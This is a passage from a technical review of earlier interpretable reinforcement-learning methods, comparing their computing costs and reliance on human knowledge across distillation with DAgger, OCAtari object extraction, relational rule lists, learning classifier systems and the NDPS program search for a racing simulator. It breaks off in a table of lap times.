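# Earlier Methods for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning: Their Computing Cost and Their Need for Human Knowledge

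## What an interpretable policy is and what it can cost

Interpretable reinforcement learning tries to produce agents whose decision rules, called policies, a person can read. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, shifting towards behaviour that earns more numerical reward. Its best-known successes, in board games, video games and robotics, rely on neural networks, whose weights reveal almost nothing about why the program acts as it does. Researchers have looked for policies in more readable forms: lists of if-then rules, decision trees, short programs, equations and rules of logic. Getting such a policy usually takes extra computation, extra human preparation or both, though how much of each is disputed.

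### States, actions and return

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting on an environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action, and receives a reward and a new state. In Pong, the Atari table-tennis game that serves as a test case in much of this literature, the state can be the positions of the ball and the two paddles. The actions are moving up, moving down and staying put, and the reward is +1 for a point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise. The agent starts with no information about how the ball will move or which actions score.

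The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function R that gives the reward for taking an action in a state, a set of probabilities for the state that comes next, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An agent that follows π and collects the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on obtains the discounted return

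G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The discount gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Many algorithms look for the best policy by estimating a Q-function. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. It satisfies Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, π(s′))], where s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible next states. An agent that has the best policy's Q-function can follow that policy by picking the action with the highest value in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the Q-function, as in DQN (deep Q-network), or the policy itself, as in PPO (proximal policy optimisation).

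### Reasons to read a policy

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, proposed writing policies in a small programming language partly because symbolic methods can then verify them. These methods can prove that a property holds for every state in some range, whereas testing covers only the states tried.

An agent may also earn high rewards while pursuing the wrong goal. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) takes the standard example, Pong, from earlier work. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions are 99.9 per cent correlated, so an agent can play well by watching the opponent and mostly ignoring the ball. The score in the normal game does not reveal this flaw, but many policies fail in a modified game where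 the opponent stands still after returning the ball. If the policy were readable, anyone could see that it tests the opponent's position.

Someone who finds such a fault will want to correct it. In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. The instruction manual says the task is to rescue divers, but the game awards points for shooting enemies and none for picking up a diver. An agent that maximises reward therefore learns to shoot and leaves the divers behind. If the policy is readable, a person can add a rule that sends the submarine to the surface once a diver is aboard. If the policy is a neural network, the usual remedy is to change the reward or the inputs and retrain it.

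A policy can be readable without being trustworthy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points out that an interpretable model gives its users enough information to decide whether to trust it, and that they may just as well find grounds for distrust.

### Readable by construction or explained afterwards

*A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) uses "interpretability" for a quality of the model itself and "explainability" for any outside attempt, usually after training, to clarify the workings of a model that remains opaque. An importance map, for example, explains a decision by highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced it, but it does not show how the network used that information. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) adds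 that such explanations may not reflect the network's actual decision process at all. According to *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023), they fail to reveal that a Pong agent is following its opponent.

Rudin and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation to it in which race was an important variable, and concluded that race was important in COMPAS too. The inference was faulty because an approximation can produce similar outputs in a different way, and it remains unclear how COMPAS depends on race.

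A decision tree can either explain a network that stays in control or replace it. A tree that only explains the network needs to mimic it faithfully. If the tree replaces the network, its own performance matters more than its fidelity, as Glanois and colleagues note. The methods discussed here replace the network.

Calling a tree or a program "interpretable" does not specify how much of it a person can understand. The usual standard is simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) suggests that a person fully understands a model only if they can use its parameters to work through every calculation from input to output in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer either to the model's total size, which affects whether anyone can read it through, or to the computation needed for a single decision. These can differ greatly: a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves contains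 1,023 tests, but each decision uses only 10. Lipton concludes that no class of models is inherently interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

He also separates simulatability from decomposability, the requirement that each input, parameter and calculation have an intuitive meaning. A tree with three tests is easy to simulate, but it does not help readers who don't know what the tested quantities mean.

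Interpretability is hard to measure without human subjects. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse et al., 2025) uses the time a policy takes to produce an action as a proxy for Lipton's effort per decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it through. Every policy is first rewritten as plain sequential code. Without that step, policies of the same class but very different sizes appeared almost equally readable, which contradicts user studies.

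In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) use a simpler measure, the number of leaves in a tree. They start from trees that copy neural networks and cut branches away, re-running the policy to check that its reward holds up. On a simulated spacecraft-landing task, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 236.5 on average and a pruned one with 32 leaves scored 206.4. The scores varied widely between episodes, and some trees of intermediate size did worse than the 32-leaf tree, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The experiment still suggests that much of a copied tree can be unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic concede that leaf count may not reflect how well people understand a tree and that user studies are still necessary.

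(The word has a second sense in current work. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) it denotes how far an explanation helps somebody to predict a model's outputs. Lipton's sense, working through the model itself, is the one that applies to readable policies.)

### Distillation and direct optimisation

There are two main ways to get a readable policy. In distillation, researchers first train an ordinary neural network with whatever algorithm works best, then fit a tree or program to its behaviour. The network is called the oracle because its actions are treated as correct, though they may not be. In direct optimisation, there is no oracle, and the learner searches among readable policies for one with a high return.

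Direct optimisation is the harder problem in theory. Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, guided by the gradient, the direction in which performance improves fastest. A tree or a program has no gradient to follow, because moving a test or swapping an action changes its behaviour abruptly. Some methods soften the tests during training so that a gradient exists. Even so, Glanois and colleagues found in 2021 that most direct methods with fully interpretable policies had dealt only with toy problems, because good performance and readability become harder to achieve together as tasks grow.

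Distillation splits the problem into two steps, and the second is ordinary supervised learning, where the learner fits known answers to known inputs. Its weakness is that the resulting policy can be large, because a behaviour that a network represents easily may not have a short description. Kohler and colleagues observe in their workshop paper that trees have to grow deep to represent what a network does, whereas direct optimisation tends to give simpler policies but is unstable or needs built-in assumptions.

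The obvious way to distil an oracle is to record its actions and fit a policy to the recording, which is called behavioural cloning. Its well-known defect is that the copy eventually makes a mistake and lands in a state the oracle would never have reached, where it has no data to guide it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how these mistakes can compound. If the copy disagrees with the oracle in a fraction ε of the states the oracle visits, and the penalty is at most 1 per step, the extra penalty over T steps can grow as T²ε. For an error rate of one in a thousand and an episode of 1,000 steps, that bound is 1,000, which is the largest total penalty possible anyway.

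Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, and most later distillation methods build on it. In its simplest form it runs as follows.

1. Let the oracle act in the environment, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a first readable policy to these data.
2. Run the readable policy itself and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Label each of those states with the action the oracle would have taken there.
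4. Add the labelled states to all the data gathered so far.
5. Refit the readable policy on the whole collection and return to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the version that performs best in validation.

The learner thus gets instruction in the situations that its own errors create. Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and enough data, some policy in the sequence has an expected total cost of at most

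J(oracle) + uTε_N + a constant

Here J(oracle) is the oracle's own expected cost, and u is the most that a single departure from the oracle's choice can add to the cost if the oracle takes over afterwards. ε_N is the error of the best available policy on the states gathered over N rounds. If the oracle can recover quickly from a mistake, u is small and the penalty grows in proportion to T instead of its square. In the example above, with u = 1, the penalty falls from 1,000 to 1 plus the constant.

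"Best available" means best within the chosen class of policies, which limits the guarantee's value to anyone who wants a small tree. If no tree of 16 leaves comes close to the oracle, ε_N is large, and further rounds of DAgger will not reduce it. Kohler and colleagues found some evidence of this in their 2025 comparison, for which they produced roughly 40,000 distilled policies of several kinds. DAgger beat behavioural cloning on simple control tasks and on simulated robots. The distilled policies almost always matched their oracles on the simple tasks, but on the robots and on Atari games they did worse than their oracles on average.

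### Where the named quantities come from

A policy is readable only if its inputs are quantities a person can name. An Atari agent normally receives the screen as pixels, and a test on the brightness of one pixel among thousands has no useful meaning to a person. Readable policies therefore work on symbolic states, which are lists of quantities such as the ball's height or the player's horizontal position. In some tasks the simulator already reports such quantities, for example angles and speeds, but for Atari games somebody has to extract them.

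The most common tool for this is OCAtari, which Delfosse and colleagues built in two versions. The first finds objects in the image. The Atari console had little memory, so programmers drew most objects in a few fixed colours. A colour filter can therefore find them, with help from human knowledge about where each object may appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores share a colour, so a person specifies a region of the screen to tell them apart. The second version reads the console's 128 bytes of working memory, where the game stores information about the objects. It is about 50 times faster than the first and can follow objects that blink or overlap.

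The bytes are not labelled, however. To decode them, the developers had people, random agents and trained agents play each game while the image-based version tracked the objects. They then looked for correlations between the objects' positions and the bytes. They could also change a byte and see what changed on the screen. Some games needed more work because a position may be split between an anchor and an offset, or share a byte with other information. At publication, the memory reader covered 44 games and the image-based version covered 46.

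Neural networks that discover objects in the image by themselves would remove most of this labour, but in 2023 they were much less reliable. Delfosse and colleagues compared F1 scores, which combine missed objects and false detections into one figure out of 100, on seven games. The memory reader averaged 94, against 77 for the detector SPOC and 31 for the detector SPACE. (The memory reader's accuracy is its agreement with OCAtari's own colour-based version.)

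A symbolic state also limits what a policy can learn, because the policy can use only the information that someone chose to include. OCAtari defines objects as small things the player can interact with, so it treats the maze walls in Ms. Pac-Man as background and leaves them out of its list of objects, although the player needs them to navigate. Similarly, a Seaquest agent whose inputs omit the oxygen gauge cannot learn to surface for air when the gauge runs low.

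### The charge of 2024

Kohler, Delfosse and their colleagues introduced INTERPRETER, a method that distils neural networks into short tree-shaped programs. They wrote that existing solutions "are inefficient or require many human priors". A human prior is anything people supply that narrows what the learner can find. The criticism covers NUDGE and SCoBots, which two of the five authors, Delfosse and Kersting, had also worked on.

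The sentence is hard to test. "Inefficient" suggests slow computation, and the same abstract describes INTERPRETER as fast, but the paper's introduction lists different problems: some earlier methods return too many decision rules, others have been tested only on toy problems, and others need carefully designed primitives, which are ready-made building blocks that the policy can call. None of these problems concerns running time, and "many" has no threshold.

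The charge becomes testable if one asks the same eight questions of every method, four about cost and four about priors.

| List | Item | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The learner's computation | Time and hardware needed to find the readable policy |
| Cost | The oracle's training | The same for any neural network that the method copies |
| Cost | Environment samples | Steps of interaction, for the oracle and for the learner |
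| Cost | Size of the result | Leaves, rules or terms that a reader must get through |
| Priors | Inputs | Named quantities that people chose or decoded |
| Priors | Vocabulary | Predicates, functions and operators the policy may use |
| Priors | Program outline | A grammar, template or tree shape fixed beforehand |
| Priors | Action primitives | Controllers or skills that the policy calls ready-made |

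The computing used to train the oracle should be listed separately because it is easy to leave out. INTERPRETER extracts a program in minutes on a laptop processor, but the Atari oracles it copies were first trained for 20 million time steps on a DGX cluster, a group of Nvidia servers built for machine learning. Extraction adds only minutes for somebody who already has a trained network, but somebody starting from nothing has to train the oracle too.

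Someone else may also have done the work behind a policy's inputs. A team that downloads OCAtari does no decoding of its own, but its policies still depend on choices that other people made for each game, so the list includes this prior knowledge. It also includes the size of the resulting policy, because people can't interpret a policy that is too long to read, however quickly it was produced.

Reducing the computing a method needs often requires more human knowledge, and vice versa. A human-written outline reduces the number of programs a learner must search, and a good primitive means it has one less skill to learn. The charge that earlier methods need either heavy computing or extensive human knowledge is therefore a strong one. To refute it, a method must need little of both, on a task hard enough to be a meaningful test. The natural baseline is an ordinary neural network, which needs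 no outline or set of primitives and can often learn from raw pixels, but produces a policy that nobody can read.

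## Early rule lists: hand-made vocabularies and evolved rules

Two early families of methods learned policies made of if-then rules, but they relied on human knowledge to very different degrees. One searched for a short list of rules written in a language for describing groups of objects. The other, which dates from the 1970s, started with random rules over strings of bits and improved them through simulated evolution.

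### A language for groups of objects

In *Approximate Policy Iteration with a Policy Language Bias*, Fern, Yoon and Givan (2011) describe a system they entered in a 2004 planning competition. It learns policies for planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A state is a set of facts about objects, for example that block A is on block B. The facts use predicates from the problem's definition, such as "on", "holding" and "clear" (nothing is on top of the block).

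The learner combines these predicates into descriptions of sets of objects. Suppose the task is to clear everything off the red blocks. The following two-rule policy works for any number of blocks:

1. putdown(x): x ∈ holding
2. pickup(x): x ∈ clear, x ∈ (on* (on red))

Under the first rule, the agent puts down any block it is holding. The second rule applies when its hand is empty. The expression (on red) means the blocks directly on top of a red block, and the star extends this to every block higher in the same tower. The agent therefore picks up a block that has nothing on it and is somewhere above a red block. If a green block is on a blue block that is on a red one, the agent moves the green block to the table, then the blue one. If a rule allows several actions, the agent takes the first in a fixed order.

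Most planning problems also state a goal, such as a particular arrangement of blocks. For every predicate, the system automatically adds one version that is true if the fact holds in the goal, and another that is true only if the fact holds both now and in the goal. A rule can then refer to "blocks in a correctly built tower" without anyone defining that concept.

The user limits how complicated the rules can become. The depth d is the number of levels in a description. For example, "red" has depth 1, (on red) has depth 2 and (on* (on red)) has depth 3. The length l is the number of conditions in a rule, so the pickup rule above has length 2. Every extra level multiplies the number of descriptions the learner must consider.

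### Learning the list from simulations

The system needs a simulator that can start from any state, try any action and return a possible next state. This requires more than ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent cannot go back and try a different action. Given a current policy, the method repeats these steps.

1. Draw a practice problem. For each legal action a in its starting state s, simulate taking a and then following the current policy, for h steps in all. Do this w times and average the total rewards to get an estimate Q̂(s, a).
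2. Take the action with the highest estimate, move to the next state and repeat the simulations there. Record the states and estimates along the way.
3. After 100 such runs, learn a new rule list from the records.
4. Make this list the current policy and return to step 1, until performance stops improving.

Each action normally earns −1 until the agent reaches the goal. The experiments did not discount rewards, so Q̂ was minus the average number of actions needed to reach the goal, with any simulation that never reached it counted as −h.

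Step 3 builds the list one rule at a time. For each type of action, the learner starts with a rule that has no conditions, such as "pick up anything", and adds conditions one by one, keeping the b best candidates at each stage. The score of a rule is the number of recorded states it covers plus its total advantage over the old policy π. For an action a in state s, the advantage is

Δ(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − Q̂(s, π(s))

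The learner appends the best rule to the list, discards the states that rule covers, and repeats until no states remain. Because it uses the values of all the actions, it can accept a harmless mistake in one state to avoid a serious one elsewhere.

This resembles distillation, but it uses no neural network. Simulations improve on the current list's behaviour, and the next list imitates the improved behaviour.

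Fern and colleagues prove that the number of runs needed for such copying grows slowly with the size of the language. Let H be the set of policies the language allows. If the target policy belongs to H and the learner finds a policy that agrees with every recorded action, then

n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

runs are enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the copy's value is at most 2V_max(ε + γʰ) below the target's. V_max is an upper limit on the size of the return. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a language with 10²⁰ policies requires about 490 runs, and one with 10⁴⁰ policies about 950. The guarantee doesn't cover the experiments, which used no discounting and a greedy search that may miss a matching list. It also doesn't help if the language contains no good policy, which turned out to matter.

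The simulations require a lot of computation. One round can take up to n × h × m × w × h simulated steps. With 100 runs (n), a horizon of 100 steps (h), 20 legal actions (m) and one simulation per action (w), that is up to 20 million steps. Fern and colleagues report that their own program takes about five hours per round, and estimate that rewriting it in a faster programming language would make it five to ten times faster.

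A random policy almost never reaches the goal on a problem with 20 blocks, so at the start of training every action looks equally bad. Fern and colleagues therefore begin with easy problems, which the system generates by making n random moves from a starting state and using the resulting arrangement as the goal. Once the policy solves more than 90 per cent of these problems, the system increases n until the success rate drops below 80 per cent. In the blocks world, the walks grew from 4 moves to 14, 54 and 334. After eight rounds, or roughly 40 hours at the reported speed, the policy solved all the test problems generated by walks of 10,000 moves.

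### Where the vocabulary was good enough

Fern and colleagues compared their learned lists with FF, a leading general-purpose planner of the time, which searches for a new plan for each problem. Each system had 100 seconds per problem. The table gives success rates on the largest problems in each domain.

| Domain | Rules in the learned list | Learned list | FF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, 50 balls | 5 | 100% | 100% |
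| Briefcase, 50 items | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| Elevator, 60 floors and 30 people | 7 | 100% | 100% |
| Schedule, 50 parts | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, 50 blocks | 11 | 100% | 28% |
| Freecell, 4 suits of 13 cards | 38 | 0% | 47% |
| Logistics, 10 cities and 30 packages | 38 | 0% | 100% |

In five domains, a short list of rules solved every problem, often after the system had trained on much smaller ones. The system learned its blocks-world list from problems with 20 blocks, and the list worked unchanged with 50. But the rules are harder to read than their number suggests. One of the seven Elevator rules has six conditions, and many conditions contain several nested relations.

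In Freecell, a card game, and Logistics, a delivery problem with trucks and aeroplanes, the lists were longer and failed on all the large problems. Fern and colleagues blamed much of this on the rule language. A good Logistics policy must identify packages on a truck that is already in their destination city, but the language could not express this concept with the predicates available. The researchers could not write a good policy in it themselves. The learner also failed to capture improved behaviour in rules. At one stage, the simulations solved 97 per cent of the Logistics practice problems, but the list learned from them solved only 70 per cent.

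In Freecell, random walks often end in positions with no legal moves, so the practice problems were unlike real games. The learned list solved 93 per cent of problems from long random walks but only 36 per cent of standard problems of the same size.

Results were also mixed when actions could fail at random. The system solved every standard test problem in a simplified delivery domain and 95 per cent in a blocks world with coloured blocks. It solved none in Boxworld, a fuller version of the delivery task. In the 2004 competition, it came second of three, against programs hand-written for each domain.

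An earlier experiment by the same team gives more direct evidence that vocabulary matters. In *Inductive Policy Selection for First-Order MDPs* (2013, work dating from 2002), Yoon, Fern and Givan used a similar language but learned from small problems that a planner had solved. They then added two concepts by hand for the delivery domains: packages not yet at their destination, and packages going to the same city as one already in the selected vehicle. The success rate rose from 93 to 99 per cent in one version and from 85 to 94 per cent in another.

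Extra concepts helped less in a domain where the agent could paint blocks, raising success only from 42 to 58 per cent. Letting nine separately learned lists vote on each action raised it to 97 per cent, but Yoon and colleagues concede that such a committee is hard to analyse. Their hand-written policies, which used a richer language, succeeded every time in all six domains.

The language did save some human work. Yoon and colleagues point out that earlier relational reinforcement learning, which also worked with objects and relations, required people to define predicates such as "above". The star operator builds that concept from "on". People must still choose the original predicates, as they must for later systems such as NUDGE, which learns logic rules for games.

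### Rules that evolve

A learning classifier system needs no description of objects and relations. John Holland proposed the idea in 1976, and two years later he and Judith Reitman presented the first working version, CS-1. CS-1 received the state of its environment as a string of bits and held a population of rules, each with a condition and an action (Bull, 2014, *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*).

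Conditions consist of the characters 0, 1 and #, where # matches either bit. The condition 1#1 therefore matches both 101 and 111. At each step, CS-1 collected the matching rules, ranked them by how specific they were and how much reward they predicted, and chose an action at random from the ten best, with better rules more likely to win. (Conditions could also refer to the previous action and to a small internal memory.)

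The system then has to work out which rules to credit for a reward that may arrive many steps later. CS-1 kept a record of every rule that had acted since the last reward. When a new reward arrived, CS-1 adjusted the predictions of those rules and sharply reduced any that had been too high.

In 1980 Holland replaced this with the bucket brigade, which passes reward back along a chain of rules. Each matching rule bids an amount proportional to its strength, a running measure of its past earnings, and to how specific its condition is. The winning rules' bids go to the rules that acted one step earlier, while the environment's reward goes to the rule that produced the last action. Suppose rules A, B and C act in turn and C earns a reward. The next time this happens, C's bid is larger, so B earns more, and on later runs A does too.

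Stewart Wilson later brought this closer to standard reinforcement learning in a simplified system called ZCS. If S is the total strength of the rules that supported the last action, r the reward and S′ the total strength of the rules supporting the next action, the update is

S ← S + β(r + γS′ − S)

where β is a learning rate between 0 and 1 and γ is the discount factor.

A genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection, creates new rules. It picks two successful rules as parents, cuts both conditions at the same point and swaps the ends. For example, cutting 11#0 and 0#01 in the middle gives 1101 and 0##0. Random mutations may change further characters, and the offspring replace weak or little-used rules. CS-1 ran the algorithm after every ten rewards and, judging by its description, without mutation.

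### Why the populations became hard to read

CS-1 had trouble keeping more than a few different rules in its population, the opposite of the problem later systems had. Its first maze had seven locations and two actions, and could be solved with two general rules, one for going left and one for going right. Even so, the genetic algorithm had to run separately for each action to stop one rule from taking over the population.

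Wilson's XCS changed this in 1995 and became the most studied system of this kind. Bull explains that XCS bases a rule's fitness on how accurately the rule predicts its reward, regardless of the reward's size. A rule that correctly predicts that a bad action will earn nothing is therefore as fit as one that correctly predicts a large reward. XCS tries to learn the value of every action in every state, so it needs rules even for actions it will never choose.

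The rules also overlap. To estimate the value of an action, XCS averages the predictions of all the matching rules that support it, giving fitter rules more weight:

Q̂(s, a) = Σᵢ fᵢpᵢ(s) / Σᵢ fᵢ

Here pᵢ(s) is the prediction of rule i in state s, and fᵢ is its fitness. To work out one decision, a person has to find all the matching rules, calculate an average for every action and compare the results. Even if each rule is simple, the policy as a whole is not simulatable unless it has few rules.

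One remedy is to evolve complete sets of rules, as "Pittsburgh" systems do. Each member of the evolving population is a full policy that competes with the others, whereas in "Michigan" systems such as XCS, each member is a single rule and the whole population is the policy. The best-known Pittsburgh system for reinforcement learning was SAMUEL, which learned to evade missiles in a flight simulator in 1990. Pittsburgh systems can produce much smaller policies, but they have to test every candidate policy in the environment.

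### Two ways of evolving rules on a frozen lake

Bishop, Gallagher and Browne (2023), in *Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, built two new Pittsburgh systems and compared them with XCS on FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal while avoiding holes. The agent's only input is its coordinates, and each rule's condition is a rectangle of cells. The researchers used grids of 4×4, 8×8 and 12×12 cells and tested each with sideways-slip probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

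The simpler system, PPL-DL, evolves an ordered list of rules and follows the first one that matches. PPL-ST also learns to predict, for each rule, the reward that will follow and how much that reward varies. It then follows the matching rule with the greatest strength, which is the predicted reward minus its standard deviation, so it favours rules that work reliably.

PPL-ST matched PPL-DL on the smallest grid and did better on the larger ones. Against XCS, it won in six of the twelve environments, tied in two and lost in four. It beat XCS on all three grids when the chance of slipping was 0.5, but did not beat it on the 12×12 grid at the two intermediate chances of slipping. Bishop and colleagues had predicted a consistent advantage as the environments became harder, but they rejected that hypothesis.

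PPL-ST kept its policies much smaller. The table shows the average number of rules when the chance of slipping was 0.3. The middle columns give separate counts for XCS's whole population and for the rules that support its chosen actions.

| Grid | Ice cells | XCS, all rules | XCS, rules for chosen actions | PPL-ST, rules for chosen actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 11 | 194.9 | 83.4 | 6.5 |
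| 8×8 | 53 | 615.7 | 272.2 | 18.4 |
| 12×12 | 114 | 1,458.9 | 697.6 | 35.2 |

On the largest grid, a list of the best action for each ice cell would have only 114 entries, about a sixth of the number of rules XCS used for its chosen actions. XCS had found rules that could work well in many cells, but not a short description of the policy.

The PPL-ST policies were small partly because Bishop and colleagues fixed the number of rules at 7, 21 or 42, depending on the grid. Later methods that train rule lists by gradient also fix the shape in advance. A PPL-ST rule takes more work to apply than a PPL-DL rule, because the reader has to calculate a predicted reward from the coordinates before comparing it with those of other matching rules.

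The computation was enormous for such a small task. On the 12×12 grid with slipping, PPL-ST tested each of 672 candidate policies 30 times from each of 114 starting cells, and used another 10 episodes per policy to train the rules' predictions. Over 250 generations, this came to

250 × 672 × (114 × 30 + 10) = 576,240,000 episodes

XCS used several orders of magnitude fewer episodes than PPL-ST. Bishop and colleagues gave each system the same number of breeding events, because running XCS for as many episodes as PPL-ST would have taken too long. The comparison therefore doesn't show which system learns more from the same experience. The tests can run in parallel on many processors, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of episodes. For comparison, the researchers calculated the best possible policy for each grid with value iteration, a standard algorithm that uses the known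 rules of the environment.

Coordinates also limited what the evolved rules could express. A rectangle cannot express "next to a hole", so the rules had to fit the layout of one map, and Bishop and colleagues evolved new ones for each environment. The blocks-world list could move from 20 blocks to 50 because "on" means the same thing however many blocks there are. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison of the computing needed for training, but the vocabulary clearly supplied knowledge that evolution otherwise had to find. Without it, XCS accumulated hundreds of rules, and PPL-ST needed a fixed limit and hundreds of millions of episodes to keep to a few dozen.

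## Programs that fill in a human sketch: NDPS

Evolution had to find the structure of the earlier rule lists. In the framework that Verma and colleagues introduced in 2018, Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL), a person instead writes the outline of a policy, called a sketch, and an algorithm fills in the missing parts. Their algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), also copies a neural network, so it uses both human knowledge and a lot of computing, the two things criticized in the 2024 charge. They also ran the search without the sketch and without the network, which gives some idea of how much each contributed.

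### A sketch for driving a car

The main test was TORCS (The Open Racing Car Simulator), in a practice mode that leaves out race strategy such as pit stops. At each time step, the policy receives readings from 29 sensors and sets the car's acceleration and steering. The sensors include RPM, which measures engine speed, and TrackPos, which measures the car's position relative to the middle of the track.

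The policy language contains constants, variables, ordinary operators and two functions that read a sensor's history. "Peek" returns a single reading, such as the latest one, and "fold" combines several readings, for example by adding them up. A PIRL policy can therefore react to how a quantity has been changing as well as to its present value.

Even this small language allows a vast number of programs, almost none of which can drive. The sketch is a grammar that allows only programs of a certain shape. For TORCS, Verma and colleagues assumed that a good driver could switch between several PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, a standard engineering tool. A PID controller pushes a measured quantity towards a target value. Its output is a weighted sum of the current error, the accumulated recent error and the change in the error since the last reading.

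| Part | Form fixed by the sketch | Left to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| P | Target minus latest reading | Which sensor to read |
| I | Sum of (target minus reading) over the five latest readings | Which sensor to read |
| D | Previous reading minus latest reading | Which sensor to read |
| Controller | c₁P + c₂I + c₃D | The three weights |
| Condition | A weighted sum of sensor readings is above 0; several can be joined by "and" or "or" | The weights and the number of conditions |
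| Program | A controller, or "if condition, then program, else program" | The number of branches, with up to five nested ifs |

The definition treats the target as a constant known in advance, although the targets in the published programs differ between branches and between tracks. In any case, the most important design decision, to use PID controllers to drive the car, comes before any learning.

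### How the search works

Verma and colleagues found that trying out variations of a program and keeping those that earn more reward works poorly, because a small change to a program can change its reward erratically. Matching a competent driver's action at each moment is easier. NDPS therefore first trains a neural network to drive, then looks for a program that matches the network's actions. It trains the network with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a method suited to continuous actions such as turning a steering wheel.

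1. Let the network drive one lap. Record the sensor histories it encounters and the actions it takes.
2. Generate a pool of programs that fit the sketch and behave like the network on these histories. Run them all on the track and keep the one with the highest reward.
3. Let the current program drive a lap. Add the histories it encounters to the collection, each labelled with the action the network would have taken.
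4. Make variants of the current program. Replace its constants with blanks, remove some of its parts and regrow them according to the sketch, trying shorter versions first. This produces templates, which are programs whose numbers are still missing.
5. For each template, look for the constants that bring its actions closest to the network's.
6. Keep the closest variant and measure its reward. If the reward has risen, return to step 3. If it has not, stop and return the program from the previous round.

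The distance in steps 5 and 6 is

d(e) = Σₕ ‖e(h) − e_N(h)‖

where h runs over the collected histories, e(h) is the program's action and e_N(h) is the network's. To find the constants, NDPS uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the values tried so far and uses it to choose the next ones.

Step 3 follows DAgger, but NDPS uses the network only as a guide and relies on reward to choose the starting program and decide when to stop. Verma and colleagues report that the result depends heavily on the starting program, which is why step 2 tests a pool of them. They also prefer simple programs, so if two programs have lap times within a second of each other, NDPS returns the one with fewer conditionals.

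The method used to find the constants also affects how well the program performs. On three small control problems with two or three possible actions, Verma and colleagues also tried an SMT solver, a tool that searches for numbers satisfying a set of logical constraints. They used it to find constants that reproduced as many of the network's actions as possible. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and a score of 195 counts as solving the task. The program scored 183 with the solver's constants and 143 with those from Bayesian optimisation, while the network scored 198. In MountainCar, the program passed the official threshold with the solver's constants but not with those from Bayesian optimisation. But the solver did not scale well to continuous actions, so the driving experiments used Bayesian optimisation.

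### Reading the program

NDPS found the following program for acceleration on Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks. It is rewritten here in ordinary notation, where Σ is the sum of the five latest values.

```
if −0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then 3.97 × (0.44 − RPM) + 0.01 × Σ(0.44 − RPM)
     + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
else 3.97 × (0.40 − RPM) + 0.01 × Σ(0.40 − RPM)
     + 48.79 × (previous RPM − RPM)
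```

The first line checks whether the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. If it is, the second line applies a PID controller that aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale. Otherwise, the last line applies the same controller with a target of 0.40, so the car drives a little more slowly when it is off centre.

Suppose the engine speed has been steady at 0.42. In the middle of the track, the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10, or about 0.08, so the car accelerates. Off centre, the same reading gives about −0.08. The third term opposes sudden changes in engine speed. If the engine speed has risen by 0.01 since the last reading, this term lowers the output by 0.49, six times what the first term contributes in the example.

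The steering program is even simpler, with a single PID controller that reads TrackPos and has a target of 0, the middle of the track. Together the two programs use only 2 of the 29 sensors. The sketch allowed all 29, so the search selected these two.

Reading these programs shows that they do not look ahead. The car cannot slow down for a bend until it has begun to drift off centre, and even then its target engine speed drops only from 0.44 to 0.40. It has to drive the whole lap at a pace that suits the difficult bends, which probably explains much of its slowness on Aalborg. On the easier track, CG-Speedway-1, NDPS found programs of the same form but with targets of 0.64 and 0.60.

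The short formulas also made proofs possible. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration output changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They could not do this for the network, which had three layers of 600 units. Reluplex, a leading verification tool of the time, had handled networks at most 300 units wide. They also proved that the acceleration output always stays between −54.53 and 53.03, but this bound is not useful because the simulator limits the value to a much narrower range.

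### What the sketch and the network contributed

The table gives average lap times over a three-lap race. "None" means that the search found no program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

| Version | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
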